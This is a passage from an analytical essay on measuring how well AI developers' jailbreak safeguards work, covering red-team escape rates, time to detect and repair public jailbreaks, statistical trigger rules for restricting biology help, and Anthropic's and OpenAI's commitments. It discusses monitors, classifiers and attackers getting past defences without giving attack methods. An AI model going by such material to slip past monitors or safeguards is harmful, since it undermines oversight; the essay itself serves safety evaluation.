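A company can't measure the rate of successful attacks, so it has to rely on things that happen often enough to count, such as the escape rate of red-team attempts. It can also measure how soon its monitors detect an attempt or a new jailbreak, and how long a repair takes.

Together, the last two determine how much of the time attackers have a working public jailbreak:

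share of time exposed = (days to notice + days to repair) ÷ days between new jailbreaks

Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public every 60 days, and a company takes five days to notice it and three to repair it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak 13% of the time, which is within the range Anthropic expected in 2025. To get this down to 1%, the company would have to notice and repair each jailbreak within about 14 hours. Anthropic can build and test a new classifier in less than three hours, so most of the time the company could save is in noticing jailbreaks and deploying repairs.

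The average matters most for attackers who need many days of access, while the number of separate openings matters more for someone who needs one afternoon. The company in this example would have about six openings a year, even if it halved the length of each.

A company could measure detection by having testers carry out long mock attempts through ordinary accounts and recording which query led to the first flag. In 2025 Anthropic planned to test how well its monitoring classifiers identified bounty participants who were getting past its defences. By February 2026 it had given offline monitoring a lower priority, so it may now have less evidence about detection than about blocking.

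All these measures depend on the skill of the attackers in the tests. A company could report a low escape rate by hiring a weak red team. One of Anthropic's goals is for its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. If outsiders kept finding jailbreaks that the internal team had missed, that would suggest the company's reported escape rate was too low.

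### Rules that tighten access

Measurements protect people only if bad results lead to action. Greenblatt's limit of three open FBI investigations is one rule for when to act, but a company could act earlier by using test results.

Suppose a company runs 50 independent red-team attempts every three months. It considers an escape rate of 1% tolerable and wants to detect a rise to 5%. If enough attempts escape, it restricts advanced biology help to vetted users until it fixes the problem.

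| Escapes that trigger the restriction | Chance of restricting access when the true rate is 1% | Chance when the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | 92% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 72% |

The stricter rule would restrict access unnecessarily in about 40% of quarters, while the looser one would miss a fivefold rise in the escape rate more than 25% of the time. If the restriction mostly requires biologists to show credentials for a few weeks, the stricter rule is probably justified. A company that had to shut down its whole service would have a much stronger reason to wait for the second escape.

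Developers have made few binding promises of this kind. In its 2025 report, Anthropic promised to investigate meaningful changes and take corrective action within 30 days, but it described its list of possible responses as examples rather than commitments. Clymer and colleagues assume the same response time, but 30 days would be far too slow if a jailbreak made one-day attempts possible.

OpenAI has shown that it will stop work over a safety concern. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI was responding to what its Astra model could do in cyberattacks, whereas the rule in the example responds to how well safeguards perform.

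OpenAI also records, under its governance framework, the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If it published those conditions with the test results, outsiders could see when it should tighten access. At present, the people who decide whether a product's safeguards have become too weak are usually the same people who would have to restrict it.

Competition could loosen the limits. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because the developers with the weakest protections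 would then set the pace. A company's limit on the risk it adds can therefore loosen even if the weapons are as deadly as before and the safeguards work no better.
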